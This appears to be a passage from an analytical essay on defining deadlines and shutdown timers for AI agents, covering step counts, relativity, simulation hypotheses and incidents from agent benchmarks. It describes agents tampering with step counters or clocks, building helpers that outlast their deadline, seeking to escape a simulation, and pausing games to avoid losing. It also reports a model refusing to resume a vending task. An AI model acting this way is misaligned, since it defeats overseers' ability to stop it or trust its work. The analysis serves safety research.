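Variable steps also make it hard to compare agents fairly. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo (2009) rejected limiting a test to a set number of cycles because, if the agent's speed is unknown, the test could last milliseconds or years. Limiting physical time causes other problems. He imagines students who do as many exercises as they can in half an hour. One gets 4 out of 5 right, while another answers 5,000 at random and gets 50 right. The guesser ranks higher if the test counts total correct answers, but lower if it uses the average score per exercise.

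An agent can raise its average score by choosing when to stop. Suppose it gains or loses one point on each exercise, and guessing averages zero. A guesser that stops at a well-chosen moment when it is ahead can expect an average of about 0.58. Hernández-Orallo proposes counting fewer exercises the longer the agent has been idle. If it did ten exercises in the first three minutes of a 30-minute test and then stopped, only the first exercise would count. He proves that in the long run this removes the gain from stopping permanently, although agents can still gain from shorter delays.

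### When the world does not wait

Thinking doesn't count toward the deadline in these examples, but the environment can still change in the meantime. Someone may take the laundry away while the robot plans. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) calls it unrealistic to assume that the environment can pause while the agent chooses, or that the time between decisions is fixed. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), the environment advances by one frame at regular intervals and applies a default action, usually doing nothing, if the agent hasn't chosen one in time.

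If the environment keeps running while the agent thinks, "100 steps" could mean 100 actions by the agent or 100 frames of the environment. An agent that needs eight frames to choose each action can take only 12 actions in 100 frames. Russell and Subramanian count time in the second way, since an agent that is still computing takes a null action while time advances. Under a limit in frames, thinking and waiting use up the available time much as they do on a wall clock. Designers who want a step count to limit an agent's deliberation therefore need to include the steps in which it takes no action.

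Language-model agents usually learn in environments that wait for them to act, such as coding and mathematics tasks. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake, two video games that require planning ahead and reacting quickly. In the real-time versions, the game moved on each time the model had produced a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen a move. The researchers measured time in tokens because token counts don't depend on hardware speed, and they cite earlier work in which these counts closely tracked wall-clock time.

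A model trained only on games that paused until it moved lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval between game updates fell from 400 tokens to 50. Another version, trained with a fixed token budget, had its reasoning cut off at the limit and was forced to move. It lost 43% on tasks like those in its training. Schneider and colleagues got the best results by training the model in real time, showing it each new state of the game while it was still reasoning, and gradually shortening the interval. This version lost 18% on tasks like those in its training and 31% on a task it had not trained on, where the fixed-budget version lost 54%.

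The comparison suggests that limiting the tokens in each step helps a model act in time, but that it does better if it also learns when more thinking is worth the delay. Training in environments that pause while the model thinks might also help explain why GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated much better with a limit in turns than with one in minutes, though neither experiment tested this.

### Helpers with their own counts

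An agent could use one of its steps to start another agent. If the new agent's counter begins at zero, the original limit doesn't bind it, and ten copies with 100 steps each have 1,000 steps between them. The designers could make each copy inherit the number of steps remaining, or make all the copies draw on one shared total. But the agent could also run a simple script or hire a person, and neither would have a step counter for the designers to set.

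Critics have objected that a time-bounded agent has no reason to give its helpers a deadline. To test this, suppose the laundry robot has a flat deadline in steps and builds a helper that folds four shirts a minute. The robot values only the shirts folded by its own last step, so a helper that stops then is worth the same to it as one that carries on for years. It therefore builds whichever helper takes fewer steps to build. It won't use an extra step to write a stopping rule, or to remove a time limit the helper already has.

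The tie disappears when the robot doesn't know how long its remaining steps will last. A helper that stops too early folds fewer shirts before the deadline, and the robot loses nothing if the helper runs past it. If the robot limits the helper to ten minutes and then makes a six-hour tool call, the helper folds 40 shirts during the call instead of the 1,440 it would fold without a limit. So an agent with a deadline in steps can have a reason to build helpers that keep running, unless its utility function also penalises helpers that outlast the agent.

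The objection is weaker for the helper's goals. Suppose the robot will take its last step in ten minutes, and the helper's battery can power either ten minutes of folding at four shirts a minute or twenty minutes at two and a half. A helper that values folded shirts equally whenever it folds them will choose the slower rate because it can then fold 50 in total, but it will fold only 25 of them before the robot's last step. A helper that shares the robot's deadline will fold 40 in that time. The robot therefore has a reason to give the helper's utility function the same deadline, but no reason to make the helper switch off afterwards. If the helper is a script without goals of its own, the only remaining problem is that the robot has no reason to make it switch off.

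Other agents can also give the robot a reason to build something that lasts. Suppose a neighbouring machine with no deadline offers to fold 20 shirts now in return for a helper that will work for it next year. The robot doesn't value anything that happens next year, so it accepts if building the helper reduces its own folding by fewer than 20 shirts. This incentive comes from the difference between the two agents' horizons, so it doesn't depend on which clock the deadline uses.

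### The counter is part of the world

In AIXI, the cycle number k is outside the environment, so no action can change it, but a real agent has to store its count somewhere. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch proposes replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function and points out that in any version that could run, the agent's hardware is part of the environment. A powerful agent then has to consider how its actions affect its own code and data, which would include its step counter.

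Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, build this into the definition of an agent in two stages. First, they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory. The agent can propose what its code should be at the next step, but the environment determines what it actually is. Then they let the environment run the agent as well, so that the environment also decides how much computation the agent gets. The value of an agent is then

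V(π_<t) = Σ_π_t ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

Here π_t is the agent's code and memory at step t, π_<t is everything before step t, and π_1:t is everything up to and including step t. The function ρ gives the probability that the environment produces π_t, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight on step t. If γ_t is set to zero from some step onwards, this becomes a time-bounded utility function with a flat deadline.

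The t in this formula counts steps of the whole system. The agent's own count, if it keeps one, is stored in some of the bits of π_t. The environment can run the agent's program quickly, slowly or not at all, so the system might be at step 1,000 while the agent's counter shows 12.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells and gets one unit of utility for each step that a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to dodge them. If the agent also kept a step counter, that would be another pattern in the cells, and a glider could change it from 90 to 10 without the agent doing anything.

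The step count can also become ambiguous on an ordinary computer. Suppose the laundry robot, with a limit of 100 steps, saves a backup at step 40 and crashes at step 70, and a technician restores the backup. The robot's counter and memory are back at step 40, but its processor has run 70 steps, and the shirts from the missing 30 are still on the table. The robot has 60 steps left if the deadline refers to the counter, but 30 if it refers to the steps the processor has run. The robot could find both numbers in its logs, but not which one its deadline refers to, so "the agent's own steps" can itself leave referent uncertainty.

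If the robot's utility depends on the recorded number of steps, it has the same reason to tamper with the counter as with a clock display. At one shirt per step, it could use its last step to reset the counter to zero, giving up one shirt for the chance to fold 100 more, and repeat this at the end of each round. If the deadline refers to the steps the robot has actually taken, the robot needs an accurate count. In the three-step puzzle with the trap, an agent jumps at step 1 and loses utility for a step in B if its count is one too high, and never jumps if its count is one too low. Either mistake leaves the agent with a utility of 0 instead of 1.

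## Deadlines and reference frames

In the examples so far, the laundry robot stays in one room, where its own clock and the wall clock keep practically the same time. Clocks that move differently, or sit at different heights in a gravitational field, drift apart even if both are perfect. Omohundro touched on this when he said that space-time might differ from his chess machine's model. Under relativity, a fast or widely spread agent also has some control over when its deadline falls.

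### Time along a path and time in a frame

An agent can measure proper time with a single clock that it carries. Coordinate time has to cover events everywhere, so measuring it takes many clocks. Ashby and Patla (2024), in *A Relativistic Framework to Establish Coordinate Time on the Moon and Beyond*, describe setting it up with a grid of synchronised clocks, all traceable to one ideal clock at a chosen point. The coordinate time of an event is the reading on the grid clock next to it.

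A clock that moves through the grid at speed v falls behind. For every year that the moving clock counts, the grid clocks count γ years, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At 0.9c, γ is 1/√0.19, or about 2.29. If the robot flies out and back at that speed and spends one year on board, it returns to Earth about 2.29 years after it left.

Frames also disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Suppose two frames assign time zero and position zero to the same event, and the second frame moves at speed v in the direction of increasing x. An event at time t and position x in the first frame then has the time

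t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

in the second. Let the zero event be the moment when the deadline passes on Earth, and suppose that a machine near a star 4 light-years away finishes folding a shirt 0.1 years later in Earth's frame. In a frame moving at 0.1c towards the star, γ is 1.005 and

t′ = 1.005 × (0.1 − 0.1 × 4) ≈ −0.30

so the machine finishes the shirt 0.30 years before the deadline. In a frame moving at 0.1c the other way, it finishes 0.50 years after. No experiment picks out one of these frames as the one that is really at rest, so "before the deadline" has no frame-free meaning for this shirt.

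An event comes after the deadline in every frame if a light signal sent from Earth at the deadline could reach it, and before the deadline in every frame if light from the event could reach Earth by then. At a distance of 4 light-years, that leaves an eight-year window in which the order depends on the frame. For a shirt five metres from the robot, the window lasts about 33 billionths of a second.

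### What the agent gains from each reading

Suppose the robot's limit is one year of its own proper time, and it has n helpers on Earth that each fold as fast as it does. If it stays at home, it can count n + 1 robot-years of folding. If it travels and gets back just as its year ends, it can count nγ. Travelling is better when γ is greater than 1 + 1/n. This requires a speed above about 0.87c with one helper, but only about 0.14c with a hundred.

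The robot gets no extra time to think. Like an agent with a step limit that makes a long tool call, it gains because more time passes in the outside world before it reaches its limit. A penalty for lateness doesn't discourage the trip if it uses the robot's clock, because by that clock a robot that returns after 2.29 Earth years is not late. In principle, the robot can reach any future Earth date before its deadline. At 0.9999c, one year on board takes it about 71 years into Earth's future. The practical obstacle is energy. A one-tonne craft at 0.9c has roughly as much kinetic energy as the electricity that the world's power stations generate in a year, so a proper-time deadline can give a powerful agent a reason to acquire a great deal of energy.

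An agent with several bodies may have no single proper time. If one body stays on Earth while another makes the trip at 0.9c, 2.29 years have passed on the Earth body's clock when they meet, and one year on the traveling body's. If the time limit is eighteen months, the deadline has passed for the body on Earth but not for the one that traveled.

A deadline in Earth's coordinate time instead discourages fast travel. A robot that spends an Earth year at 0.9c has only 159 days of its own time to think and act, so it has a reason to stay slow unless it wants something at its destination. It also can't affect anything more than one light-year away before the year ends, because no signal can get there in time. The choice of reference frame for the deadline therefore makes a large difference only if the agent has a long deadline or is already spread out when it starts.

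The designers also have to fix the frame in advance. Suppose they give the robot ten years but define "before the deadline" by whatever frame the robot is at rest in when the ten years end on Earth. At the start, the robot sends an order to the machine near the star, and the machine receives it after four years and begins folding. In Earth's frame, six years of that folding count. If the robot accelerates to 0.1c towards the star just before its deadline, its new frame puts another 0.4 years of the folding before the deadline. At 0.9c it would gain 3.6 years. Accelerating raises the robot's utility without changing anything at the star.

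### How little this matters on Earth

Navigation satellites show the size of these effects near Earth. According to the section *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* in Ashby's *Relativity in the Global Positioning System*, the clocks in GPS satellites run faster than clocks on the ground by about 4.46 parts in ten billion, or 38.6 microseconds a day. The satellites' speed slows their clocks, but their height in Earth's gravitational field speeds the clocks up by more. The two effects cancel in an orbit about 9,545 kilometres from Earth's centre. In lower orbits, the effect of speed is larger, so clocks run slower than those on the ground.

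An error of this size would ruin GPS, so engineers set the satellite clocks slightly slow before launch. GPS World's *Inside the Box GPS and Relativity* calls 38 microseconds a day "a deal-breaker" for users who expect the time to within 100 nanoseconds. For a deadline, though, the error is trivial. A robot in a GPS orbit would reach a ten-minute proper-time limit about a quarter of a microsecond early by clocks on the ground. Over the chess machine's year, the difference would be 14 milliseconds.

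NTS-2, a satellite launched in 1977, carried the first caesium clock in orbit. Its engineers weren't sure how large the clock's relativistic correction should be, or whether it should slow the clock or speed it up, and some doubted that the clock needed one. They built in a correction that they could switch on later, let the clock run without it for about 20 days, and measured a gain of 442.5 parts in a trillion, where general relativity predicted 446.5. An agent could settle similar doubts about its physics by measurement, but it would still be uncertain what the time in its utility function refers to.

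The differences grow slowly with distance from Earth. Ashby and Patla calculate that a clock near the Moon's equator gains 56.02 microseconds a day relative to one near Earth's equator. *A comparative study of time on Mars with lunar and terrestrial clocks* (Ashby and Patla, 2025) estimates that the average gain on Mars is 477 microseconds a day, or about a sixth of a second a year.

Even for the Moon, "coordinate time" is ambiguous without a named frame. *Relativistic Time Modeling for Lunar Positioning Navigation and Timing* (2025) compares several official and proposed timescales. Lunar Coordinate Time runs about 1.5 microseconds a day slower than Earth's coordinate time, although clocks on the Moon's surface run faster than clocks on Earth's. The two comparisons differ because Earth's coordinate time leaves out the slowing that Earth's gravity causes at the surface. Lunar Coordinate Time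 loses 1,280.8 microseconds a day, or nearly half a second a year, relative to the coordinate time of the whole solar system.

Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026, travelling at about 61,000 kilometres an hour, as IBTimes UK reported in *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. By the formula for t′, Earth's frame and the probe's frame differ by about five seconds over which moment on the probe coincides with a deadline on Earth. The signal delay is a much bigger problem for stopping an agent there, because an order sent at the deadline would arrive a day late. The choice of frame would shift a deadline by months only if the agent travelled at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light or acted across light-years.

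### Whose years the interest runs on

A version of this question also arises in economics. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a half-joking paper drafted in 1978, Krugman (2010) asks how a merchant from the planet Trantor should calculate the interest cost of sending a cargo to Earth and back at close to the speed of light. If each leg takes N years in the planets' shared frame, the cost of the voyage grows by a factor of (1 + r)^(2N) at interest rate r. If the merchant uses the ship's clock instead, the exponent is divided by γ.

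The choice of clock can decide whether the voyage is worth making. At 5% interest, with two ten-year legs at 0.9c, an outlay of 100 credits has to bring in 265 by the planets' clocks but only 153 by the ship's. Krugman points out that the merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor instead, and the bond's value on the ship's return doesn't depend on how much time has passed on board. The interest should therefore be calculated in the planets' years. He shows that this still holds if the merchant settles on Earth, provided that someone travels the other way and will buy the bond.

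Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008), a blog post about the paper, notes that a traveller could leave a penny in the bank, take a very fast trip, and return as a billionaire having hardly aged. At 5% interest, this would take about 519 years on the planet. For only one year to pass on board, the ship would have to travel at 99.9998% of the speed of light. Interest accrues in the planet's time, while the traveller's impatience depends on the ship's time. The robot with a proper-time limit exploits the same difference.

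Krugman chooses the planets' frame because the bond earns interest in the planets' time. He doesn't claim that this frame is physically privileged. Designers could reason similarly about a deadline. If they want the agent to be finished by the time they need the laundry room, the relevant clock is their own. But no market makes the agent use that clock, so the designers have to specify it in the utility function.

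### A deadline on which all observers agree

Proper time doesn't require choosing a reference frame, because every observer calculates the same value for it. *Moral relativity*, a forum post about giving less weight to future people, recommends it for that reason. Another post, *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, argues that "sooner is better" leads to paradox if no frame is special. A commenter on that post preferred to count bad events per unit of subjective time, pointing out that otherwise someone could improve a simulated world just by running it slowly while its people are happy.

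Wilkinson (2022), in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, works through this problem for outcomes that each contain infinitely many good lives, which simple totals cannot rank. One method adds up the value within a growing region of space and time around a starting point, and ranks as better the outcome whose total eventually becomes and stays larger. The shape of the region depends on the frame. In his example, a visitor to the planet Erid would set the planet drifting very slightly without ever affecting its inhabitants' lives. The visit makes the outcome worse when measured in one frame, but better when measured in the frame of the drifting planet.

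Wilkinson rejects letting each agent use its own frame, because an agent could then make an outcome better by speeding up, as the robot that accelerates just before its deadline could. He also considers accepting only the verdicts that hold in every frame, but this leaves even a case as simple as Erid undecided.

Wilkinson's solution uses proper time and its counterpart for distance. Observers agree on which events lie within a given proper time of the starting point. However, the region containing these events is infinitely large and can contain infinite value. He therefore uses starting points in the agent's past, because the agent can still affect only a finite part of each region around them.

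A deadline based on the same measure has the same defect, though he doesn't discuss deadlines. Suppose an event counts if a clock travelling to it at constant speed from the robot's starting point would show no more than ten years. With t in years and x in light-years, the condition is t² − x² ≤ 100. On Earth, the deadline falls after ten years. But a shirt folded 99.5 light-years away, a hundred years after the start, also counts, because √(100² − 99.5²) is just under ten. At any time, there are places far enough away that the deadline hasn't passed there, so the robot has a reason to send fast probes outwards.

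Wilkinson's repair works here too. The designers can measure from a point b years before the robot started, at the same place, and raise the limit to b + 10 years. The deadline on Earth does not change, and the deadline for everything the robot can affect has passed after 10 + 50/b years, which is 60 years if b is one year and 15 if b is ten. But which point counts as "the same place" b years earlier depends on the reference frame, so the designers still have to choose one. Wilkinson can avoid the choice because in his theory one starting point is enough to rank two outcomes as long as no other gives the opposite ranking, whereas a deadline has to be at a definite time.

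### When the agent learns new physics

The designers might not know that they have a choice to make. The agent might start with a model that has only one kind of time and adopt a relativistic one later. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for a change of model that may leave an agent's old goal without a clear meaning. Its example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

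De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into a set of probabilities over old states, and giving it the corresponding utility. A program searches for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour, and the agent's observations, as accurately as possible. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that there are five. The program matched the new right-hand end with the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions.

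For events on Earth, this approach should preserve a deadline well, because the old and new physics agree there to within a tiny fraction of a second and de Blanc requires that two models with nearly the same structure translate into each other with little change. The shirt folded 4 light-years away is harder, because one translation puts it after the deadline and another puts it before. If the program gave each translation a probability of one half, the agent would count it as half a shirt. This split changes what the agent has reason to do, while splitting the middle of the corridor was harmless because neither of the old middle positions had any utility.

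De Blanc also wants the translation to depend only on the models' structure, not on how anyone labels their states. In special relativity, the laws have the same form in every steadily moving frame, so the laws alone don't determine which frame to use. The program would need to use something else in the model, such as the position and motion of Earth.

He also leaves open how to handle models in which time is continuous and models whose steps differ in length, both of which affect deadlines directly. If the old model used one-second steps and the new one used half-second steps, a 600-step deadline that stayed at 600 steps would fall after five minutes instead of ten.

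An agent that cares only about its own observations would avoid the crisis, since it receives the same kinds of observation whatever it believes about physics. A deadline that refers to a clock's display would survive for the same reason. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent may manipulate such a signal, as the laundry robot did when it froze its clock at 14:09:59.

### The time-machine objection

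One critic of the shutdown timer considered an agent that gives some credence to a physics in which it could travel back in time and improve its earlier score. Once its time is up, this agent might try desperately to build a time machine, however unlikely it is to succeed.

The timer's defender gave two replies. The first was that the agent can gain only a limited amount by improving its past, and that the designers set the reward for shutting down above that limit. Suppose the laundry robot has folded 32 shirts and loses the equivalent of 50 shirts if it runs late. If it went back with its plan already made, it could fold four shirts a minute for the full ten minutes, for a total of 40. Suppose it could also cancel the penalty by going back. Trying to build the machine is then worthwhile only if the robot's credence in success is above 50/58, or about 86%.

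However, the reply depends on the limit. If more planning kept making the robot faster, it could plan for a day after the deadline and go back to fold 7,230 shirts. A credence of 0.7% would then be enough. The shutdown timer caps the reward at each step, so the reply succeeds for that proposal. Under a flat deadline, the robot has nothing to lose by trying, so any credence above zero is enough.

The defender's second reply was that every reinforcement-learning algorithm they knew of treats past reward as unchangeable. This is true of the finite-horizon Bellman equation, which leaves out rewards from earlier steps. The defender was less sure about a system that develops its own goals during training, but would still bet that it wouldn't try to change the past. The reply doesn't cover an agent whose utility function scores the whole history of the world, because if its physics allows the past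 to change, its score can change too.

The choice of clock also matters if the robot can travel back in time. A robot that travels back to 14:05 is before a wall-clock deadline of 14:10 again. Its own clock has kept running forwards, so under a proper-time deadline the shirts it folds after arriving don't count, although it could still help its earlier self to fold more. On a closed timelike curve, a path that leads back into its own past, the same event can lie both before and after the deadline. Wilkinson suspects that his own method would sometimes fail in a universe with such curves, and he sets these universes aside as exotic.

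## Deadlines for an agent that may be in a simulation

A computer that runs a simulated world can return it to an earlier moment by loading a saved copy. It can also speed up, slow down or pause the world. If the laundry robot is in such a world, a deadline in simulated time and one in the host computer's time can fall at very different moments, and no clock in the laundry room shows the host's time.

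### Two clocks for one world

A simulation advances in small updates. In each one, the computer works out the next state of everything in the simulated world and moves the simulated clock on by a set amount, say a thousandth of a second. How long an update takes in host time depends on the computer's speed and what else it is running. The robot's clock, processor and memory are part of the state being computed, so they speed up and slow down together. If someone stops the computer on Friday and restarts it on Monday, the robot's next thought follows its last with no gap that it could detect. The ratio of simulated time to host time can therefore change at any moment, and the robot can't measure it.

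A program from 2013 that plays old Nintendo games is a small example. It ran each game on an emulator, software that simulates the console, and tried out many sequences of button presses before committing to one. On a fast desktop computer, 16 seconds of play took about an hour, so time in the game passed about 225 times more slowly than time on the host computer. Every so often, the program also went back to a saved state and looked for a better way to play the stretch that followed. The finished playthrough doesn't include the attempts the program discarded.

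In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) imagines simulators treating an inhabited world the same way. If someone noticed a flaw, the simulators could skip back a few seconds and rerun events without it. They could also leave out part of someone's life and supply false memories of it.

Skipping or rerunning part of the simulation would make even simulated time ambiguous. Suppose the computer simulates the laundry room from 14:00 to 14:02, jumps to 14:10, and gives the robot memories of folding in between. The clock in the room has advanced ten minutes, but the computer has simulated only two. If the computer instead simulates all ten minutes and then reruns the last five, it has simulated fifteen, and the robot remembers ten. From here on, simulated time means the time an accurate clock in the simulated world would show.

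### Why an agent might give the idea some credence

Bostrom argues that a civilisation with far more computing power than ours could run a huge number of detailed simulations of its ancestors. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none at that stage run many such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. He suggests giving the three roughly equal credence. Omohundro mentions the argument in his talk as one of several reasons a clever machine might doubt that the world is as it seems.

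A robot has a more ordinary reason to think it may be in a simulation, since designers often test robots that way. Suppose they run the laundry robot's program through 99 simulated afternoons that it can't distinguish from a real one, and then run it once in a real laundry. Bostrom's principle is that if you know what fraction of minds like yours are simulated, and have no information about whether yours is one of them, your credence in being simulated should equal that fraction. By this principle, the robot's credence should be 99% on each of the hundred afternoons.

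Bostrom thinks that people who learned they were in a simulation should change their plans very little, because observing the simulated world would still be the best way to predict it. This is plausible for people whose aims concern the world around them, but much less so for an agent whose deadline refers to host time, because ordinary observation doesn't show how much host time has passed.

### One year or a thousand

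Suppose the robot has a year instead of ten minutes, and its world runs 1,000 times faster than the host. A deadline of one simulated year then arrives after about 8.8 hours of host time, but a deadline of one host year gives the robot 1,000 simulated years.

After the robot has run for one simulated year, the first reading is closed and the second has 999 simulated years to go. Suppose the robot gives 1% credence to the possibility that it is in such a simulation and that its deadline refers to host time. In every other case, its time is up. The expected time left is

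0.01 × 999 + 0.99 × 0 ≈ 10 simulated years

so the robot is 99% sure that its deadline has passed, and yet on average it has ten times as long ahead of it as it has already run. Under a flat deadline, this gives it a reason to keep folding. Under a penalised deadline, the answer also depends on the size of the penalty.

The same 1% credence can change what the robot does during its first year. Suppose it can fold one roomful of laundry a year, or spend the first year building a machine that doubles its speed afterwards. If it were sure of a one-year deadline, it would never build the machine. With the 1% credence, folding from the start gives an expected 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 roomfuls. Building first gives 0.01 × 999 × 2 = 19.98, so it builds, even though it then folds nothing in the 99% of cases where it has only a year.

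Giving equal credence to a slow simulation doesn't cancel out the effect of a possible fast one. If the robot's world ran 1,000 times slower than the host, a host year would pass in 8.8 simulated hours. At the start of the year, a 1% credence in this case lowers the robot's expected time by less than four days, while a 1% credence in the fast case raises it by about ten years. The effects differ this much because a slow simulation can remove at most the year the robot thought it had, while a fast one can add time with no obvious limit.

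Much larger ratios are conceivable. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humanity in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. If that history covers 200,000 years, simulated time would run about six trillion times faster than host time. If the robot had a one-in-a-trillion credence that it was running at that speed with a deadline of one host year, this would add about six years to its expected time. So the robot can't dismiss fast simulations merely because they are unlikely; its credence in them has to fall faster than the ratio rises.

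### Which world the deadline refers to

On one reading, the deadline is in the time of whatever world the robot is in. If that world is simulated, the deadline is in simulated time, and the robot can follow it on ordinary clocks but has no more power over it than any other robot with a clock. The possibility of being simulated doesn't move the deadline, but it could still matter because the computer might stop running the robot's world early. If the robot has ten minutes and thinks there is a 1% chance of this each minute, it should spend about 1 minute 50 seconds planning before it starts folding, instead of two minutes. It would make the same adjustment for an equal risk of a power cut, so under this reading a robot that thinks it may be simulated behaves much like one that is sure it isn't.

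If the deadline is in host time, the robot can't use its own clocks to work out when the deadline falls unless it knows the ratio of simulated time to host time. To learn that ratio, it would need a message from outside or a flaw in the simulation that revealed what the host computer was doing. An agent that is sure it isn't simulated has no reason to look for either.

The robot may still be able to affect how much simulated time it gets. Bostrom expects simulators to save effort by filling in microscopic detail only when someone is about to look at it, but he thinks they may have to simulate computers down to their individual logic elements. If the host has a fixed amount of computing power, every data centre the robot builds could slow its whole world. Suppose a new data centre doubles the work needed for each simulated second. The 999 simulated years before the host deadline shrink to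 about 500, so the data centre helps only if it more than doubles the robot's output per simulated year. This weakens an agent's usual incentive to acquire computing power. But the effect disappears if the host adds hardware to keep the simulation running at the same speed, and the robot doesn't know whether the host will.

The third possibility is a deadline in the time of the fundamental world, the one that no computer is simulating. Bostrom points out that simulations can be stacked, since people in a simulated world could build computers and run simulations of their own. Suppose each level runs 1,000 times faster than the one below it, and the robot, which has again run for one simulated year, gives each extra level a hundredth of the credence of the one before:

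| Levels between the robot and the fundamental world | Credence | Simulated years left | Contribution to expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 999 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 999,999 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 999,999,999 | 1,000 |

Each level adds ten times as much to the expected time left as the level before it, even though it is a hundred times less likely. If the levels went on forever, the expected time left would be infinite.

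There is good reason to doubt that real stacks would behave like this, because the computer in the fundamental world has to carry out every operation at every level above it. If a second in the robot's world takes a certain number of operations, that computer's speed limits how fast the robot's world can run, however many levels lie between them, and adding levels only adds overhead. Bostrom notes that the great amount of computation required of the simulators at the bottom counts against there being many levels. But he also notes that the physics of the host's world may not resemble ours, so the robot can't calculate the limit from the physics it knows.

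If a deadline refers to time in the fundamental world, a robot that escaped into its host's world would still have to ask whether that world was simulated too. Under a host-time deadline, a robot that escaped, or made contact with someone outside, could simply read the relevant clock. Bostrom calls it somewhat obscure whether the levels of simulation must come to an end, and if they don't, a fundamental-time deadline refers to no clock. An agent that is sure its own world is fundamental doesn't face these problems, because it can use its own world's clocks.

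### Being simulated and knowing which level counts

The 1% in these calculations is the product of two probabilities. Suppose the robot assigns 10% to being in a simulation that runs 1,000 times faster than its host, and 10% to its deadline referring to host time if it is in such a simulation.

Whether the robot is simulated is a fact about the world, and the robot could find evidence about it. If it found proof that it was in the simulation, its credence in the open reading would rise from 1% to 10%, and its expected time left from 10 years to 100. If it found proof that it wasn't, the expected time would fall to zero. In either case, it would still have referent uncertainty, because it wouldn't know which level its utility function refers to. A robot with clock uncertainty, which knew its deadline was in host time but didn't know whether it was simulated, would also expect 100 more years.

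Doubt about being simulated and doubt about which level the deadline refers to are completely separate in the extreme cases. If a robot is certain that it is simulated and that its deadline is in simulated time, its problem ends when the clock in the room reaches the deadline. A robot that is certain it isn't simulated has only one level to consider, so it doesn't need to know which one its deadline refers to.

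Knowing that its deadline is in its designers' time would not resolve the robot's second doubt, because it would still have to work out whether the designers were inside the simulation with it. If they built the robot in a real laboratory and are testing it in a simulated laundry, their clock shows host time. If the whole world is a simulation, as in Bostrom's argument, the designers are in it too, and their clock shows simulated time.

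### A paused game and a closed business

The Nintendo program is one of the best-known cases of software stopping a clock to avoid an ending. It learned what counts as progress from which numbers in the console's memory went up while a person played. It then chose button presses that raised those numbers within the next few seconds. This worked badly in Tetris, where the player has to fit falling blocks together, and the program piled them up without completing any lines. Just before the next block would have ended the game, the program paused it and left it paused.

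Pausing stopped the falling blocks, but the host's clock and some of the console's counters kept running. In some games, the position in the background music kept advancing, which the program probably counted as modest progress. In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames while it searched for a promising sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters. The monsters' clock didn't count the time spent searching, much as the laundry robot's step limit doesn't stop it from spending a day planning within its first step.

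The program had no deadline in its goal and no beliefs about which clock mattered. It compared simulated futures and chose one with a better score. The Tetris example therefore supports only the narrower claim that a maximiser may stop the clock to avoid an ending if it can. The program also ran outside the simulation and controlled the emulator, whereas the robot in a simulated laundry cannot pause its own world.

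Language-model agents now run in simulations with several clocks. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models manage a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email and paying a fee of $2 a day. Each tool use moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, depending on the tool, and another tool skipped to the next day. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time. The longest run, by OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 222 simulated days. If it also took 5 to 10 hours, its simulated clock ran about 500 to 1,100 times faster than the host's.

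That is close to the factor of 1,000 in the robot's case, but the models didn't get 1,000 times as long to think. The robot's processor is part of its simulated world and speeds up with it. The vending models ran outside the simulated shop, and only the calendar jumped ahead. Each run also ended after at most 2,000 messages, whatever the simulated date, so the limit was a step count. A later version extends the setting to a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a related test of agents that run vending businesses.

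In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly assumed that ten days without sales would count as failure and end the run, when the actual condition was ten consecutive days of being unable to pay the daily fee. With less than a day left by its count, it announced that it was closing the business. The simulation had no such option, and the fee continued. The model treated the charges as theft and wrote to the FBI. When the software prompted it to carry on, it replied that the business was dead, and the software was still prompting it hundreds of messages later.

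If only tools moved the simulated clock, as Backlund and Petersson's description suggests, the shop's calendar stopped while the model refused to use them. The message count and the host's clock kept advancing. In another run, o3-mini repeatedly wrote that it was advancing the simulation to the next day, but it typed out the command instead of calling the tool. It called no tools for about 1,300 messages.

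These failures are the opposite of the one Shulman feared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped working while it still had time, and it didn't reconsider even when the charges gave it clear evidence that the business was still open. In a different run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared its business a failure, but it eventually noticed that an email about a delivery was dated after its last attempt to restock, tried again, and made some sales. All the runs used models from early 2025 or before.

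### Models that doubt the date

A model may also mistake a correct clock for a broken or staged one. In April 2025, a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had attributed 2025 timestamps to a fault in the user's system clock. When asked about this, the model apologised but still treated 3 April 2025 as about a year in the future.

Its successor, Gemini 3, was harder to correct. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* describes how, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the model in November 2025, it insisted that the year was 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. It still rejected the date after seeing news articles and screenshots. The model had no internet connection at first, and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* says that it accepted the date once it had live information.

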